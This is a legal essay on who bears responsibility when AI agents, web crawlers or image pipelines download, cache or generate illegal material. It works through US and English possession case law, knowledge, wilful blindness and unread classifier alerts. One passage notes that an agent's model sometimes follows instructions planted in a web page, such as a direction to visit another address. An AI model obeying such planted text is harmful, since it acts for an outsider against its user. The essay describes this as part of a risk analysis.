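# Who is responsible when an AI agent fetches or generates illegal material on its own

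## How an automated system comes to hold or make illegal material

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser. During ordinary work, it can download, store or generate material that is illegal to hold, make or pass on. The person who set the task may never have wanted that material and may never see it. The same can happen in a pipeline, which is software that runs a fixed series of steps, such as crawling websites, storing files and generating pictures, usually without anyone watching.

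An AI agent cannot stand trial, whether it fetches illegal material or generates it. Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law* that agents lack legal personhood but can do things that would be civil or criminal wrongs if a human did them. In Kolt's example, a start-up founder runs several agents without supervision, one of which scrapes websites for market research. If that agent collects something unlawful, responsibility falls on a person, a company or nobody. Courts decide which by applying concepts mostly older than AI: possession, knowledge, making, attribution and strict liability. The answer often depends on technical facts, especially where copies are made and who controls the machine that stores them.

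### Agents, pipelines and the people behind them

Definitions of "agent" vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent products and included only systems with four properties. Each system had to work with little human oversight and break a broad objective into smaller ones, which in practice meant using tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions. It also had to be able to change things on a computer as well as converse, and to handle under-specified instructions. The last property matters most for liability, because a user who types "compare holiday rentals" has not named any website for the agent to visit.

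An agent differs from a pipeline in how the order of its steps is decided. *Building Effective AI Agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, contrasts workflows, which follow a path fixed in code beforehand, with agents, which adjust their own process as results come in. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, draws a similar contrast and adds that agents may take unanticipated actions, and that finding the reasons may require an intensive search of the logs. The two forms mix in practice, since a pipeline can call an AI model as one of its steps. Still, a programmer chose every step of a pipeline, though not the content that passes through it, while an agent often fetches a page that nobody specifically chose.

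How closely people supervise agents varies by product. Staufer and colleagues graded autonomy on five levels, from a user who directs the work to one who only observes, and placed browser agents in the two most autonomous levels. Users of two of the five browser agents in the survey could not easily step in until the task was over. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that asks permission by default before it opens a new website, but users can switch that off, and the browser keeps working after they close their computers.

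Four parties are involved in such a system. The user gives the agent its task. The deployer is the person or firm that configures an agent or pipeline and sets it running. The developer builds the AI model or the agent product, and a host stores or carries data for others. One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, supplies both the model and the remote computer for its cloud browser. In other products, different companies fill the roles, and knowledge of the system is divided among them. Staufer and colleagues observe that when a business assembles an agent on another firm's platform, the platform provider cannot anticipate every use and the deployer cannot inspect the model's underlying behaviour.

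### Where copies arise in one browsing task

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a research agent to compare prices on 40 holiday-rental sites. Intruders have planted an illegal image on one of the sites, and neither the user nor the deployer knows.

The deployer's software sends the request to the developer's model, which returns an instruction, such as to open a certain address. The software carries out the instruction in a real browser and reports the result to the model, which returns the next instruction, and so on. When the browser opens the tampered page, it downloads the page's files and automatically saves copies of some of them in its cache so that the page loads faster next time. This can happen before the model receives anything from the page, so even a model that would refuse to handle the picture may be too late to keep it out of the cache.

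Whose machine holds the cache depends on the product. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a guide for programmers, describes a browser that runs in the deployer's environment, with nothing running on Anthropic's side. OpenAI's cloud browser keeps its cookies and browser data on a remote computer, separate from the user's device. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* describes a browser that users install themselves, with settings that let them delete cached images and files.

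The software then takes a screenshot, because the model needs the current state of the page before it can choose its next action. In the five-step loop described in OpenAI's *Computer use*, the deployer's software captures the screen after each batch of actions and sends the image to the model. Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* describes the same exchange, but the software also sends the page's address. The screenshot is a new image file that was never on the rental site, and it is sent from one company to another.

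The cache may contain images that the screenshot does not. Anthropic's tool captures only the visible part of a page, and the deployer's software can also return the page as text, without pictures. An illegal image further down the page could therefore be in the deployer's cache while the developer receives only rental prices.

Once the screenshot reaches the developer, it can enter a server log. Several retention rules apply:

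- Anthropic's *What personal data will be processed by Computer use?* gives 30 days as the default limit for deleting screenshots. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* allows longer storage where the company needs it to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law.
- OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default.
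- Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company has since 9 June 2026 kept all prompts and outputs of its Mythos-class models for 30 days, on every platform that offers them.

Some business customers negotiate "zero data retention", under which the developer does not keep their data. Even then, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as potential child sexual abuse material (CSAM) for manual review and reporting, so an illegal screenshot may outlast the harmless ones around it. Older products kept more. According to *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for a product it has since discontinued, the company kept screenshots until the user deleted the chat and then for up to 90 more days, and a limited number of authorised staff could open them.

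The agent may also write to a memory file. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory of notes that persists between sessions, in storage the deployer controls. The model checks the directory before each new task, so material saved in one session can reappear in the next. Most of these notes are text, which can itself be unlawful, as with stolen customer records. The tool can also open image files.

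The finished output is usually the first copy that a person sees. It might be a plain table of prices or a document with pictures from each site. If the user then saves the document to cloud storage or emails it to friends, the image may exist in five places, controlled by three or four different parties.

Anthropic warns that its model sometimes follows instructions planted in a page's text, including instructions to go to another address. An outsider who tampers with a page can therefore cause a download that neither the user nor the deployer chose. Anthropic's software automatically scans returned text and screenshots for such instructions, and that scan may be the only inspection a screenshot gets.

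Suppose the research agent's browser caches the image, and one screenshot containing it stays on the developer's server for 30 days. The user receives a table of prices, and no person has seen the image.

### Collecting and generating in bulk

Pipelines raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. In a second hypothetical case, the crawler, a firm runs software that follows links across the public web and stores a billion images for training an AI model. Nobody views the images, which would take one person almost 32 years at one per second without breaks. If one in a million were illegal, the firm would hold a thousand illegal files and could not identify any of them. Developers treat this as a real hazard. OpenAI, for example, says that it detects and removes CSAM from its training data. However, a filter that examines images can check only files that the software has already fetched.

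In the third case, the image pipeline, there is no illegal file at the start. Every night, a retailer's software sends product descriptions to an image generator and saves the 10,000 pictures it returns. One night, the generator returns a picture that it is a crime to possess, although the descriptions were innocent and nobody asked for such an image. Unlike the crawler, which copied something a person had put online, the generator has made a new file. The nearest human acts are the retailer's decision to run the pipeline and the developer's decision to release the generator.

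### What the law forbids

"Illegal material" means content that it is a crime or a civil wrong to hold, make, take or pass on. Which of an automated system's copies matter legally depends on which of those acts the law forbids.

Some material is illegal simply to possess, so even a forgotten cache of it is a legal problem. CSAM is the main example. US federal law and English law both punish possessing it, as well as making and distributing it. In the UK, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 also makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, unless the holder has a reasonable excuse.

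United States law treats adult obscenity differently. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court barred the states from punishing people merely for keeping obscene material at home, but federal law still punishes those who knowingly distribute it, online or off. If the planted image were of this type, caching it would matter less than sending it onward. However, a deployer could not simply assume that *Stanley* protects the cached copy, because a company's server is not a home.

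With stolen data and infringing copies, the content itself may be harmless. A business can lawfully hold a customer list it compiled, but someone who broke into a computer to get the same list holds it unlawfully. A photograph on a rental site may be free to view but still need a licence before anyone reproduces it. Copyright law restricts copying itself, with exceptions for some temporary copies, so a crawler could infringe on a huge scale even if every picture it stored were inoffensive. Neither a person nor a filter can recognise this kind of illegality from the file alone, because it depends on how the file was obtained and on what terms.

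### The forbidden act and the state of mind

A crime normally requires both a wrongful act or omission (*actus reus*), such as possessing an image, and a state of mind that the prosecution must prove (*mens rea*, or fault). *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for legal practitioners, sets out both elements for generative AI. An automated download can satisfy the outward facts of the act without any person intending it or knowing about it, so much of the argument about agents concerns fault.

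Lawyers rank fault in levels. The top four below follow the Model Penal Code, an influential 1962 template for American criminal statutes. English law uses similar terms, though their exact meaning varies with the offence.

| Rung | What it means | A deployer whose system stores an illegal file |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The person aims to do the act or bring about the result | Sends the agent out to fetch such files |
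| Knowledge | The person is aware of the relevant fact | Reads a confirmed alert about the file and keeps it |
| Recklessness | The person is aware of a serious, unjustified risk and takes it | Learns that a source often contains such files and crawls it unfiltered |
| Negligence | The person misses a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Never considers what the crawler might collect |
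| Strict liability | The prosecution need not prove fault on at least one element | Can be liable despite an innocent mistake on that element |

Just Security explains that most ordinary US criminal statutes require the accused to have known the facts that made the conduct criminal, but not that it was unlawful. Some regulatory fields, such as copyright, may require wilfulness, meaning that the accused also knew the act was unlawful. US law also treats wilful blindness as knowledge, so a person who believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it cannot plead ignorance.

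The required mental state also depends on the defendant's role. Someone who helps with another person's offence generally needs a more definite purpose than the person who commits it. Just Security infers that developers are hard to prosecute as helpers because their tools have so many lawful uses, and that the unpredictability of the models arguably also protects them from charges of committing the offence themselves. The research agent's user is in a stronger position than the developers. On the facts so far, the user is not even negligent, because a reasonable person would not expect illegal images when comparing holiday rentals.

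### Criminal, civil and regulatory responsibility

A prosecution can fail because the fault element is missing, while other claims can still proceed. In a criminal case, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the penalty may be prison. In a civil case, an injured party sues, usually for money or a court order, and only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. Organisations also have continuing regulatory duties, enforced by a public authority that can order changes or impose fines, often without proof that anyone meant harm.

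The firm running the crawler could face a police investigation over the illegal images, lawsuits from photographers over the copies, and questions from a data protection authority about why it holds pictures of identifiable people, all at once. The ICO says organisations that use AI agents remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the systems they develop, deploy or integrate. It also expects that it will be hard to work out which company in the supply chain has which duty.

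Just Security warns of an "accountability gap", in which an AI system causes real damage and there is no obvious person to punish. The gap is widest in criminal law, where punishment usually requires proof of a guilty mind. A photographer suing over images copied by a crawler would not ordinarily have to prove that anyone intended to break the law.

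## Possession: who controls a copy that software saved

To possess something in criminal law, a person must know that they have it and be able to control it. The two usually go together, as when someone keeps a magazine in a drawer, but many people never learn that their browser saves copies of files in a cache. Courts have dealt with this problem since about 2000 in cases about human users, nearly all of whom had gone looking for CSAM. Those defendants have little in common with someone comparing holiday rentals, but their cases settled much of what a prosecutor has to prove.

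US federal law punishes anyone who "knowingly possesses" CSAM but does not define possession, so judges use the ordinary meaning, which is holding something as one's own or having it in one's control. They distinguish actual possession (direct physical control) from constructive possession (power over an item or the place that contains it). Cases about computer files usually concern constructive possession because a file can't be physically held.

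### Files that a browser saved unasked

Jeffrey Tucker, a parolee in Utah, knew that his browser saved every picture he looked at. He viewed CSAM online and deleted the cached copies after each session. An investigator still recovered about 27,000 images from his hard drive, including some from browser caches. Tucker argued on appeal that he had only looked, and that the browser had saved the files "against his will".

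In *United States v. Tucker* (2002), the Tenth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, rejected both arguments. Government witnesses had testified that a user could open, copy, rename or email a cached picture like any other file, and the court held that this amounted to control. Tucker had also kept browsing, knowing that the browser was saving what he saw, so his possession was voluntary. The court expressly did not decide whether a user who did not know about the cache would be guilty of possession.

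Stuart Romm also knew about the cache. Border agents searched his laptop in 2004, and the prosecution relied on 40 images deleted from his cache and two deleted from elsewhere on the disk. Romm conceded knowledge but disputed that he controlled the images. In *United States v. Romm* (2006), the Ninth Circuit found that he did control them, because he had enlarged them, kept them on screen for about five minutes and then deleted them, and could, for example, have printed or emailed them in that time. The court also required that a person who possesses cached images at least know that the unlawful images are stored on a disk or other object in their possession. It distinguished Romm from someone whose browser caches a picture from an unwanted pop-up window.

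Four months later the same court had to decide the question that the Tenth Circuit had left open. The FBI had found 110 images in John Kuchinski's download folder and recycle bin, and he accepted responsibility for those. At least 13,904 more were in cache files. There was no evidence that he had tried to open the cache or knew it existed. Federal sentencing guidelines added two levels of seriousness for 110 images and five for more than 600. The trial judge had counted the cached files and sentenced him to 70 months in prison.

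In *United States v. Kuchinski* (2006), the Ninth Circuit vacated that sentence but left the conviction in place. The judges wrote that holding a man responsible for files he neither knew of nor controlled "turns abysmal ignorance into knowledge". A legal blogger agreed the same day in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can You "Possess" a File If You Don't Realize It Exists?*, but expected the point to matter in few cases, because someone who seeks out an image and retrieves it is guilty of knowingly receiving it, and there is usually other evidence of control.

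Not knowing about the cache, as in Kuchinski's case, is not a general defence for people who search for CSAM. The judges in his case allowed for "some other indication" of control besides the cache. Benjamin Zarn, who admitted searching for and viewing CSAM, argued that he had not known his computers were caching it. In his appeal, the Ninth Circuit (2010) repeated that a person can possess images without downloading them, by seeking them out and exercising control over them.

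### What counts as evidence of knowledge

The sharpest disagreement about caches concerned receipt, a separate federal offence with a minimum sentence of five years. David Winkler was convicted of receiving two videos that investigators found only in the cache of an office computer. He said he had just watched them and had not known that the browser would keep copies. A forensic examiner testified that a still picture enters the cache as soon as its page loads, but that these videos would have been copied only when someone clicked to play them. The videos also came from the members-only part of a website, and Winkler had repeatedly paid for access to such sites.

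In *United States v. Winkler* (2011), the Fifth Circuit upheld the conviction. Other courts had looked for knowledge of the cache, a pattern of searches, or attempts to delete files. The Fifth Circuit treated each as possible evidence but none as "talismanic". It distinguished *United States v. Dobbs*, a Tenth Circuit case from the same year. Although the defendant in *Dobbs* had searched for CSAM many times, the Tenth Circuit reversed his conviction over two cached images because nothing showed that he had seen either image or knew about the cache.

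*Crying Over the Cache* (Gant, 2012) sorts the federal possession cases into three approaches. In *Tucker*, seeking out the images and knowing the browser would save them was enough for possession. In *United States v. Bass* (2005), the Tenth Circuit inferred that knowledge from the defendant's use of two programs that wipe browsing traces. A dissenting judge objected that the majority was accepting negligence for a crime that requires knowledge. The Ninth Circuit requires both knowledge and control, but in practice it treats a user who knows about the cache as able to control it.

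These inferences depend on a person having been at the keyboard. When an agent browses, the software does the clicking, scrolling and enlarging, so a click to play a video no longer shows that a person chose to watch it. The *Bass* inference is even weaker, because a deployer might set its browsers to wipe their caches after every task to protect privacy or save disk space. That setting would show that the deployer knows caches exist, but not that it knows one of them holds an illegal picture.

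Shared computers create a similar difficulty. Keith Moreland, his wife and his terminally ill father shared two home computers, usually under Keith's login. A police officer recovered 112 images, most of them from disk space that held deleted files and was inaccessible to ordinary users. The officer could not say where the images had come from, when they had arrived or who had been using the computers. A jury convicted Keith, and the judge sentenced him to 51 months.

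In *United States v. Moreland* (2011), the Fifth Circuit reversed Keith Moreland's conviction. The court held that when several people share a place, finding contraband there does not prove that any one of them possessed it without further evidence that the person knew about it and could access it. The prosecution's browsing records showed that someone had used Moreland's email account within minutes of visiting a suspect website, at a time when both sides agreed he was at work. An agent that browses through a user's logged-in accounts can leave the same kind of record, under the user's name, of things the user never did.

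### Looking without keeping

New York's highest court went further than the federal judges. James Kent, a college professor, complained that his office computer was malfunctioning, and the technician who examined it found suspicious pictures. Two of his 136 convictions concerned a single web page that existed only in the browser's cache, and the rest concerned files he had saved and later deleted.

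In *People v Kent* (2012), the New York Court of Appeals overturned the two convictions based on cached files. Kent could not knowingly possess a cached file that he did not know existed. Viewing the page on his screen was not possession either, because possession required an affirmative act of control such as printing, saving or downloading. The cached copy could still serve as evidence that he had viewed the page and help show that he had not come across such material by accident. The court upheld the other 134 convictions because Kent had possessed those files before he deleted them.

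A lower New York court had taken the opposite view, as had courts in several other states. Pendle (2010), in *New York v. Kent*, describes their reasoning for prosecutors. A person who deliberately calls up an image controls it while it is on the screen, whether or not they know about the cache. On this view, the crime is displaying the image, and the cached file is proof that the person possessed it earlier.

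One judge in *Kent*, who agreed only with the result, objected that the majority had made it legal in New York to knowingly view CSAM online. The state legislature made it illegal later in 2012. Possession charges still required an affirmative act, and an appellate court applied that requirement again in a 2018 ruling published by New York State Courts.

Congress had already dealt with the problem in federal law in 2008, by making it a crime to "knowingly access" CSAM "with intent to view" it. The old statute covered possession and receipt but not viewing, so prosecutors had to present viewing as a form of possession and ended up arguing about caches. As Gant explains, the 2008 offence requires no possession or receipt, and a person can commit it without seeing an image.

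Someone who deliberately visits such a website can therefore no longer avoid conviction by claiming not to have known about the cache. The prosecutor can use the cached copy as evidence of the visit and need not prove that the visitor possessed it. Gant adds that the amendment helps prosecutors less when an image is found only in a cache and nothing shows that the defendant saw it.

The amendment does not cover the user in the rental example, who intended to view prices. The model's processing of a screenshot does not establish intent either, because the offence concerns what a person meant to look at. The amendment could cover a user who sent an agent to find CSAM. Keeping every copy on a remote machine would probably not help that user, because the charge does not depend on where the copies are.

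In *United States v. Bocardo* (2025), a memorandum without precedential force, the Ninth Circuit considered convictions for possession and for access with intent to view, neither of which depended on a cache. One defendant had opened an image on his own device, commented on it and deleted it. The judges held that he possessed it, citing the *Romm* test of whether a person "could" copy, print or email the picture. His co-defendant had asked another person for illegal material in order to view it, and the judges upheld his conviction for access with intent to view.

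The Ninth Circuit still counts what a person was able to do with an image, while New York courts look at what the person did. Gant sides with New York and compares the federal approach to treating a theoretical ability to lift an elephant as actually lifting one. The difference matters for agents because many products let a user watch the browser live. That user could photograph the screen at any moment, and under *Romm* that ability may count as control even if they never use it.

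### Deleted files and cloud copies in English law

English law starts from a similar position, but its knowledge requirement comes from the courts. Section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988, which makes it an offence to possess an indecent photograph of a child, does not mention knowledge. Gillespie traces the case law in *The Fault Requirement of Indecent Photographs of Children*. In *Atkins* (2000), the Divisional Court held that a defendant cannot possess a cache of photographs without being aware of it. Prosecutors can also charge the separate offence of making an indecent photograph, which has its own fault element.

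The protection in *Atkins* is limited. In *Okaro* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a person possesses a digital file, or a package of files, if they know it is there and can access it, even if they have never opened it. Someone who knew the files were there but not what they contained must rely mainly on the statutory defences. A person who has never heard of the cache can therefore still argue that they did not possess its contents, but someone who knowingly keeps a folder of unexamined downloads has much less protection.

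In *Porter* (2006), the defendant had deleted the files and could have recovered them only with specialist software. The Court of Appeal held that a person who cannot retrieve an image no longer has custody or control of it. Gillespie notes that the result depends on how the person deleted the file and on their skill and equipment. A defendant who owns recovery software and knows how to use it may still control what they deleted.

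Some phones automatically upload every picture to cloud storage, where a copy may remain after the owner deletes the picture from the phone. *Porter* did not settle whether the owner possesses that copy. Gillespie thinks they do if they knew about the automatic uploading. This test seems too broad in some cases. A person can know that their phone makes backups without realising that the backups include a particular picture, and someone who has lost access to the cloud account is in much the same position as the defendant in *Porter*.

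### The research agent's copies

The table applies these rulings to the copies in the rental example.

| Copy | Who can open it | What a possession charge would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Cache on the deployer's server | The deployer's engineers | Knowledge |
| Cache on the user's own computer | The user, with some technical skill | Knowledge |
| Cache in a remote session | The company running the remote computer | Knowledge; against the user, probably control as well |
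| Screenshot in the developer's log | The developer's authorised staff | Knowledge, until someone confirms an alert |
| Image that the agent refers to in its memory files | The deployer | Knowledge |
| Document that the user saved | The user | Knowledge, until the user sees the picture |

Two of these copies are harder cases than the table suggests. If a warning correctly tells the user that the remote browser has stored an illegal image, the user knows about the copy but may be unable to open the cache or copy anything out of it. *Porter* suggests that such a person has no control. *Romm* supports finding control only if the image also appeared on the user's screen, where they could have captured it, and *Kent* would require proof that they did capture it.

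A button that clears the remote browser's data makes possession harder to judge, because it lets the user destroy a file without being able to see it. Tucker and Romm both deleted images, and the courts counted this against them, but both men could also open and copy what they deleted, so neither ruling decides whether the power to delete is enough by itself. It would be odd if that power were enough, since a user who pressed the button after receiving the warning would create evidence of possession by getting rid of the image.

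By contrast, there is little doubt that the developer controls the screenshot in its log. The developer owns or rents the servers, decides how long they keep each screenshot and chooses which staff can open it. If only the customer could decrypt the log, the developer would have a better argument that it lacked control, along the lines of *Porter*.

At first the developer does not know that its log contains unlawful images. Unlike Kuchinski, who did not know that his computer kept copies at all, the developer designed the log to keep them. Under *Romm* this difference should not matter, because the defendant must know that unlawful images are in storage. *Okaro* is less favourable to the developer, because a log of customers' screenshots is arguably a package of files that the company knows about and can access. The company would then have to rely on the statutory defences from the outset.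 That would greatly extend a ruling about an individual's own device, and a court might well refuse to apply it to millions of images sent in by strangers.

Once a reviewer confirms that a flagged screenshot contains illegal material, the developer has both knowledge and control of it. From then on, it needs a legal basis for keeping the image for reporting.

The two legal systems also treat the user's saved document differently. Saving is the kind of affirmative act that *Kent* requires, but the user thought they were saving a table of prices with some holiday photographs. In the United States, that mistake should defeat a charge of knowing possession. In England, a user who knows that the document is on their laptop and can open it may already possess it under *Okaro*, and would have to rely on a defence. If the user notices the picture and keeps the document anyway, they have little protection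 in either system. If they delete it from a laptop that backs itself up, Gillespie's question about cloud copies arises.

The two firms behind the crawler and the image pipeline set up their software to keep the files. None of the files are in a hidden cache, and the firms can open, copy or delete any of them. Neither firm could plausibly deny control, so a charge of possession would depend on what it knew about files that nobody had looked at.

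## Knowledge: of a file, of a risk, of a share in a large collection

The crawler's operator controls a billion images and has looked at none of them. Whether it knows about the illegal ones depends on what "know" refers to. The operator might be aware of any of these facts:

- A particular file is on its servers.
- That file shows something illegal.
- Files from a certain website are likely to be illegal.
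- A collection this large must contain some illegal files, although nobody can say which.

American prosecutors in CSAM cases normally have to prove that the defendant knew what the file showed. English prosecutors who charge possession can start by proving that the defendant knew the file existed, and the defendant must then prove that they didn't know what it showed. In the United States, a person who is aware that illegal files are likely to be present can be treated as knowing about them, but only if they also took steps to avoid finding out. Courts have given the least guidance on large collections, which matter most to anyone who trains AI models on web data.

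### Knowing what a file shows

Rubin Gottesman, who ran X-Citement Video, sold an undercover police officer 49 tapes that a performer had made before she turned 18. Two months later he shipped eight tapes to Hawaii. Federal law punished anyone who "knowingly" shipped or received such a recording, but the requirement that it show a minor was in a separate clause. Read literally, "knowingly" applied only to the shipping or receiving. The Ninth Circuit read it that way and struck the statute down because it did not require the defendant to know that a performer was a minor.

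In *United States v. X-Citement Video, Inc.* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld the statute by reading it more narrowly. Chief Justice Rehnquist listed people the literal reading could criminalize, including a shopkeeper who returns developed film without looking at it and a courier who delivers a box marked "film". The Court held that a defendant must know both that the material is sexually explicit and that the performer is a minor. This did little to help Gottesman, because the trial judge had found that he knew the performer's age.

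A deployer is in much the same position as the courier, because it knows that its software carries pictures but not what they show. Under *X-Citement*, the deployer of the research agent does not knowingly receive the planted image, even if it knows that its browser stores every picture on every page. The possession offence in the same statute has the same form, so the same reasoning should apply to the cached copy.

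Justice Scalia, in a dissent that Justice Thomas joined, accused the majority of rewriting the statute. He saw nothing unconstitutional in making people who knowingly deal in hard-core pornography bear the risk that a performer is under age. That argument would apply to a firm that pointed its crawler at pornography sites, but not to an agent comparing holiday rentals.

English prosecutors have less to prove. Police found thousands of images on Cyprian Okoro's smartphone, along with an illegal video in a password-protected folder. His defence was that someone had sent him the video unasked over WhatsApp, that he had moved it into the folder by mistake and that he had never watched it. In *Cyprian Okoro (No 3) v R* (2018), which Gillespie spells *Okaro*, the Court of Appeal upheld his convictions because he had admitted knowing that he had received images and nobody disputed that he could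 open them.

The judges relied on a 2009 case about a man with a bag of DVDs. Prosecutors had to prove that he knew the bag held DVDs, but not that he knew what was on them. The Court of Appeal reasoned that requiring proof that he knew the contents as well would make the defences in the statute redundant.

The judges also said that nobody can be guilty over material of which they were "genuinely totally unaware", or over a file that they could not in practice open. They observed that internet companies store a great deal of information on people's phones without the owners' knowledge. This reasoning helps a user with a hidden cache, but it does not obviously help the crawler's operator, which built the store and knows that it is full of images.

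Once the prosecution has proved possession, the accused must prove any defence on the balance of probabilities. The defence most relevant to automated systems protects a person who had not seen the photograph and neither knew nor had "any cause to suspect" that it was indecent. Gillespie explains that it does not protect someone who looked at the photograph and misjudged whether it was indecent.

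Gillespie describes a senior Metropolitan Police officer whom a jury convicted in 2019 of possessing a video her sister had sent her on WhatsApp. No forensic evidence showed whether she had played it, but the preview frame in the chat was plainly explicit, she had kept the message open for at least 12 seconds, and she had phoned her sister within a minute of entering the chat. A deployer's dashboard can create similar evidence if it displays thumbnails of recent downloads. An engineer who opened it for another reason may have had cause to suspect the planted image.

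Gillespie treats suspicion as subjective, so a person who honestly suspected nothing keeps the defence even if a reasonable person would have been suspicious. That reading is generous to the accused, because the phrase "nor had any cause to suspect" could also cover a warning that the person received and overlooked. On that broader reading, a firm with an unopened alert in its logs could lose the defence.

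### Switching off image review

The leading American case on wilful blindness concerned a copied deep fryer. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied all but the cosmetic features of a French company's fryer from a sample bought in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not mention the copying, and the lawyer found nothing.

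In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a jury could treat the defendant, Pentalpha, as having known about SEB's patent. Under the Court's test, which it took from criminal law, a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately act to avoid learning of it.

A lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk" as knowledge. The Supreme Court found this standard too weak because a known risk can be much less than a high probability, and a person can be indifferent without doing anything to avoid learning the truth. The Court classed awareness of a substantial, unjustified risk as mere recklessness. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not extend a statute by analogy.

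Suppose the research agent's deployer pays for a service that checks every downloaded picture, and a manager switches it off. If the manager did so to save money and never thought about illegal images, the manager meets neither part of the test. A manager who knew that hackers occasionally plant such images on ordinary websites would also fail the test, because an occasional event is not highly probable.

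The position changes if the service has flagged dozens of pictures from one rental site and a reviewer has confirmed that several are illegal. A manager might then exempt the site from review to stop the alerts, while the agent keeps visiting it. That manager believes more illegal images are probably arriving and has acted to avoid seeing them, which is close to a textbook case of wilful blindness.

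A deployer that never installed any review is harder to classify. The Court required "deliberate actions", which suggests that doing nothing is not enough. Yet one of the most damaging facts against Pentalpha was its failure to tell its lawyer about the copying. A deployer that commissioned a safety audit but withheld the list of websites its agent visits would have acted in much the same way. So would one that set its filter's threshold too high to ever flag anything.

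Motive also matters, because the action must aim at ignorance. A deployer may have a respectable reason for switching off review, such as not wanting staff to look at customers' screenshots. If it did so because confirmed alerts create work, the messages sent around the time of the decision would probably show it. The manager who made that decision would find it harder to claim ignorance in England, where even a single alert might count as cause to suspect the picture it concerned.

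General warnings are weaker evidence of knowledge than confirmed files. Just Security recounts the 2014 indictment of FedEx for shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies. Prosecutors alleged that drug regulators and Congress had warned the company several times, and that it kept some of the pharmacies as customers after learning of arrests and convictions. They dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge reportedly doubted that they could prove that FedEx knew of the illegal drugs and intended their illegal distribution. A deployer that has read news reports about CSAM on the web knows much less than FedEx allegedly did.

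### An alert that nobody has read

Suppose instead that the review service stays on. At three in the morning, its classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, marks the planted picture as probable CSAM and writes an entry in a log. No employee opens the log for six weeks. The argument that the deployer knew about the picture during those weeks goes like this:

1. A company has no mind of its own, so it can know things only through whoever or whatever does its work.
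2. If an employee's job were to spot illegal images, the company would know about any image that the employee spotted.
3. The deployer gave that job to a classifier.
4. The classifier identified the image and recorded the result where the deployer could read it at any time.
5. The deployer therefore knew about the image from the moment of the log entry.

The argument is appealing because it closes a loophole. Without it, a firm could replace its human moderators with software, and the law would no longer treat the firm as knowing about the kind of material the moderators used to see.

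The argument is weakest where it substitutes a classifier for an employee. A lawyers' article on Mondaq points out that a US company's criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", in the words of a 2009 federal appeals ruling, and that AI has no intent in the conventional sense. This does not quite answer the argument, which concerns knowledge rather than intent. A hospital can learn that a patient has a fever from a thermometer, which has no intentions either, but it does so through the nurse who reads the thermometer.

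American courts have sometimes defined corporate knowledge broadly. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew, so that the bank could not avoid liability by dividing information among departments. This partly supports the argument, but each piece of the bank's knowledge was still known to some employee.

Singapore's highest court faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute about cryptocurrency. After a fault at an exchange, a trading firm's software sold currency at about 250 times the market price. The exchange argued that the firm must have known the price was a mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew and believed up to the time of the trades, and did not treat the program as having knowledge. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and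 reasonable trader would have thought on learning the facts.

On the majority's approach, the deployer knew that the classifier might flag an illegal picture, but not that it had flagged this one. Lord Mance's approach is worse for the deployer, because a reasonable person who learned of the alert would have looked at the file.

It is also doubtful that the classifier "identified" the image. Suppose one in a million of the crawler's billion images is illegal, and a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the innocent ones. It would flag 990 illegal images and about a million innocent ones, so only about one alert in a thousand would be correct. An employee who read such an alert would not yet believe that the image was probably illegal, and it is hard to see how the firm could know more if nobody had read it.

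A hash match is much better evidence than a classifier's estimate. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of pictures that their staff have examined. When a file matches a listed hash, a person has already judged the picture, so an employee who read the alert would have good reason to believe it.

Even a reliable alert doesn't give anyone knowledge of a file until somebody reads it. If the deployer could have read the log but didn't, then at most it should have known, which is only negligence. Treating alerts as knowledge would also give firms a reason to stop scanning, since a firm without a classifier would have no alerts. Wilful blindness would apply only to those firms that already believed illegal files were probable.

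But the loophole is narrower than the argument implies. If managers know that the alerts are usually right and arrange for nobody to open them, a jury can find wilful blindness without attributing knowledge to the software. In England, an unread alert may count as cause to suspect. Civil claims often require only that the defendant should have known, and the Mondaq article predicts that prosecutors and enforcement agencies will turn to civil statutes when they cannot prove a guilty mind behind an AI agent's conduct.

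### What the size of a collection proves

The crawler's operator may have no alerts at all and still be sure that it holds something illegal. If a fraction *p* of files is illegal, a file picked at random is innocent with probability 1 − *p*. The probability that all *N* files in a collection are innocent is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one is illegal is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

When *p* is very small, the result depends almost entirely on *N* × *p*, the expected number of illegal files. The table assumes that one file in a million is illegal.

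| Collection | Files | Expected illegal files | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task by the research agent (40 sites, 25 pictures each) | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| One night of the image pipeline | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| A modest dataset | 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| One year of the image pipeline | 3.65 million | 3.65 | 97% |
| The crawler | 1 billion | 1,000 | Practically 100% |

The formula treats each file as an independent draw, but illegal files tend to cluster on particular websites. A crawler that missed those sites could collect millions of files without an illegal one. In a collection of a billion files from all over the web, clustering would rarely matter. A more serious problem is that the operator has to estimate *p*. An operator with no idea of the true share of illegal files can't be certain that its collection contains one, however large the collection is.

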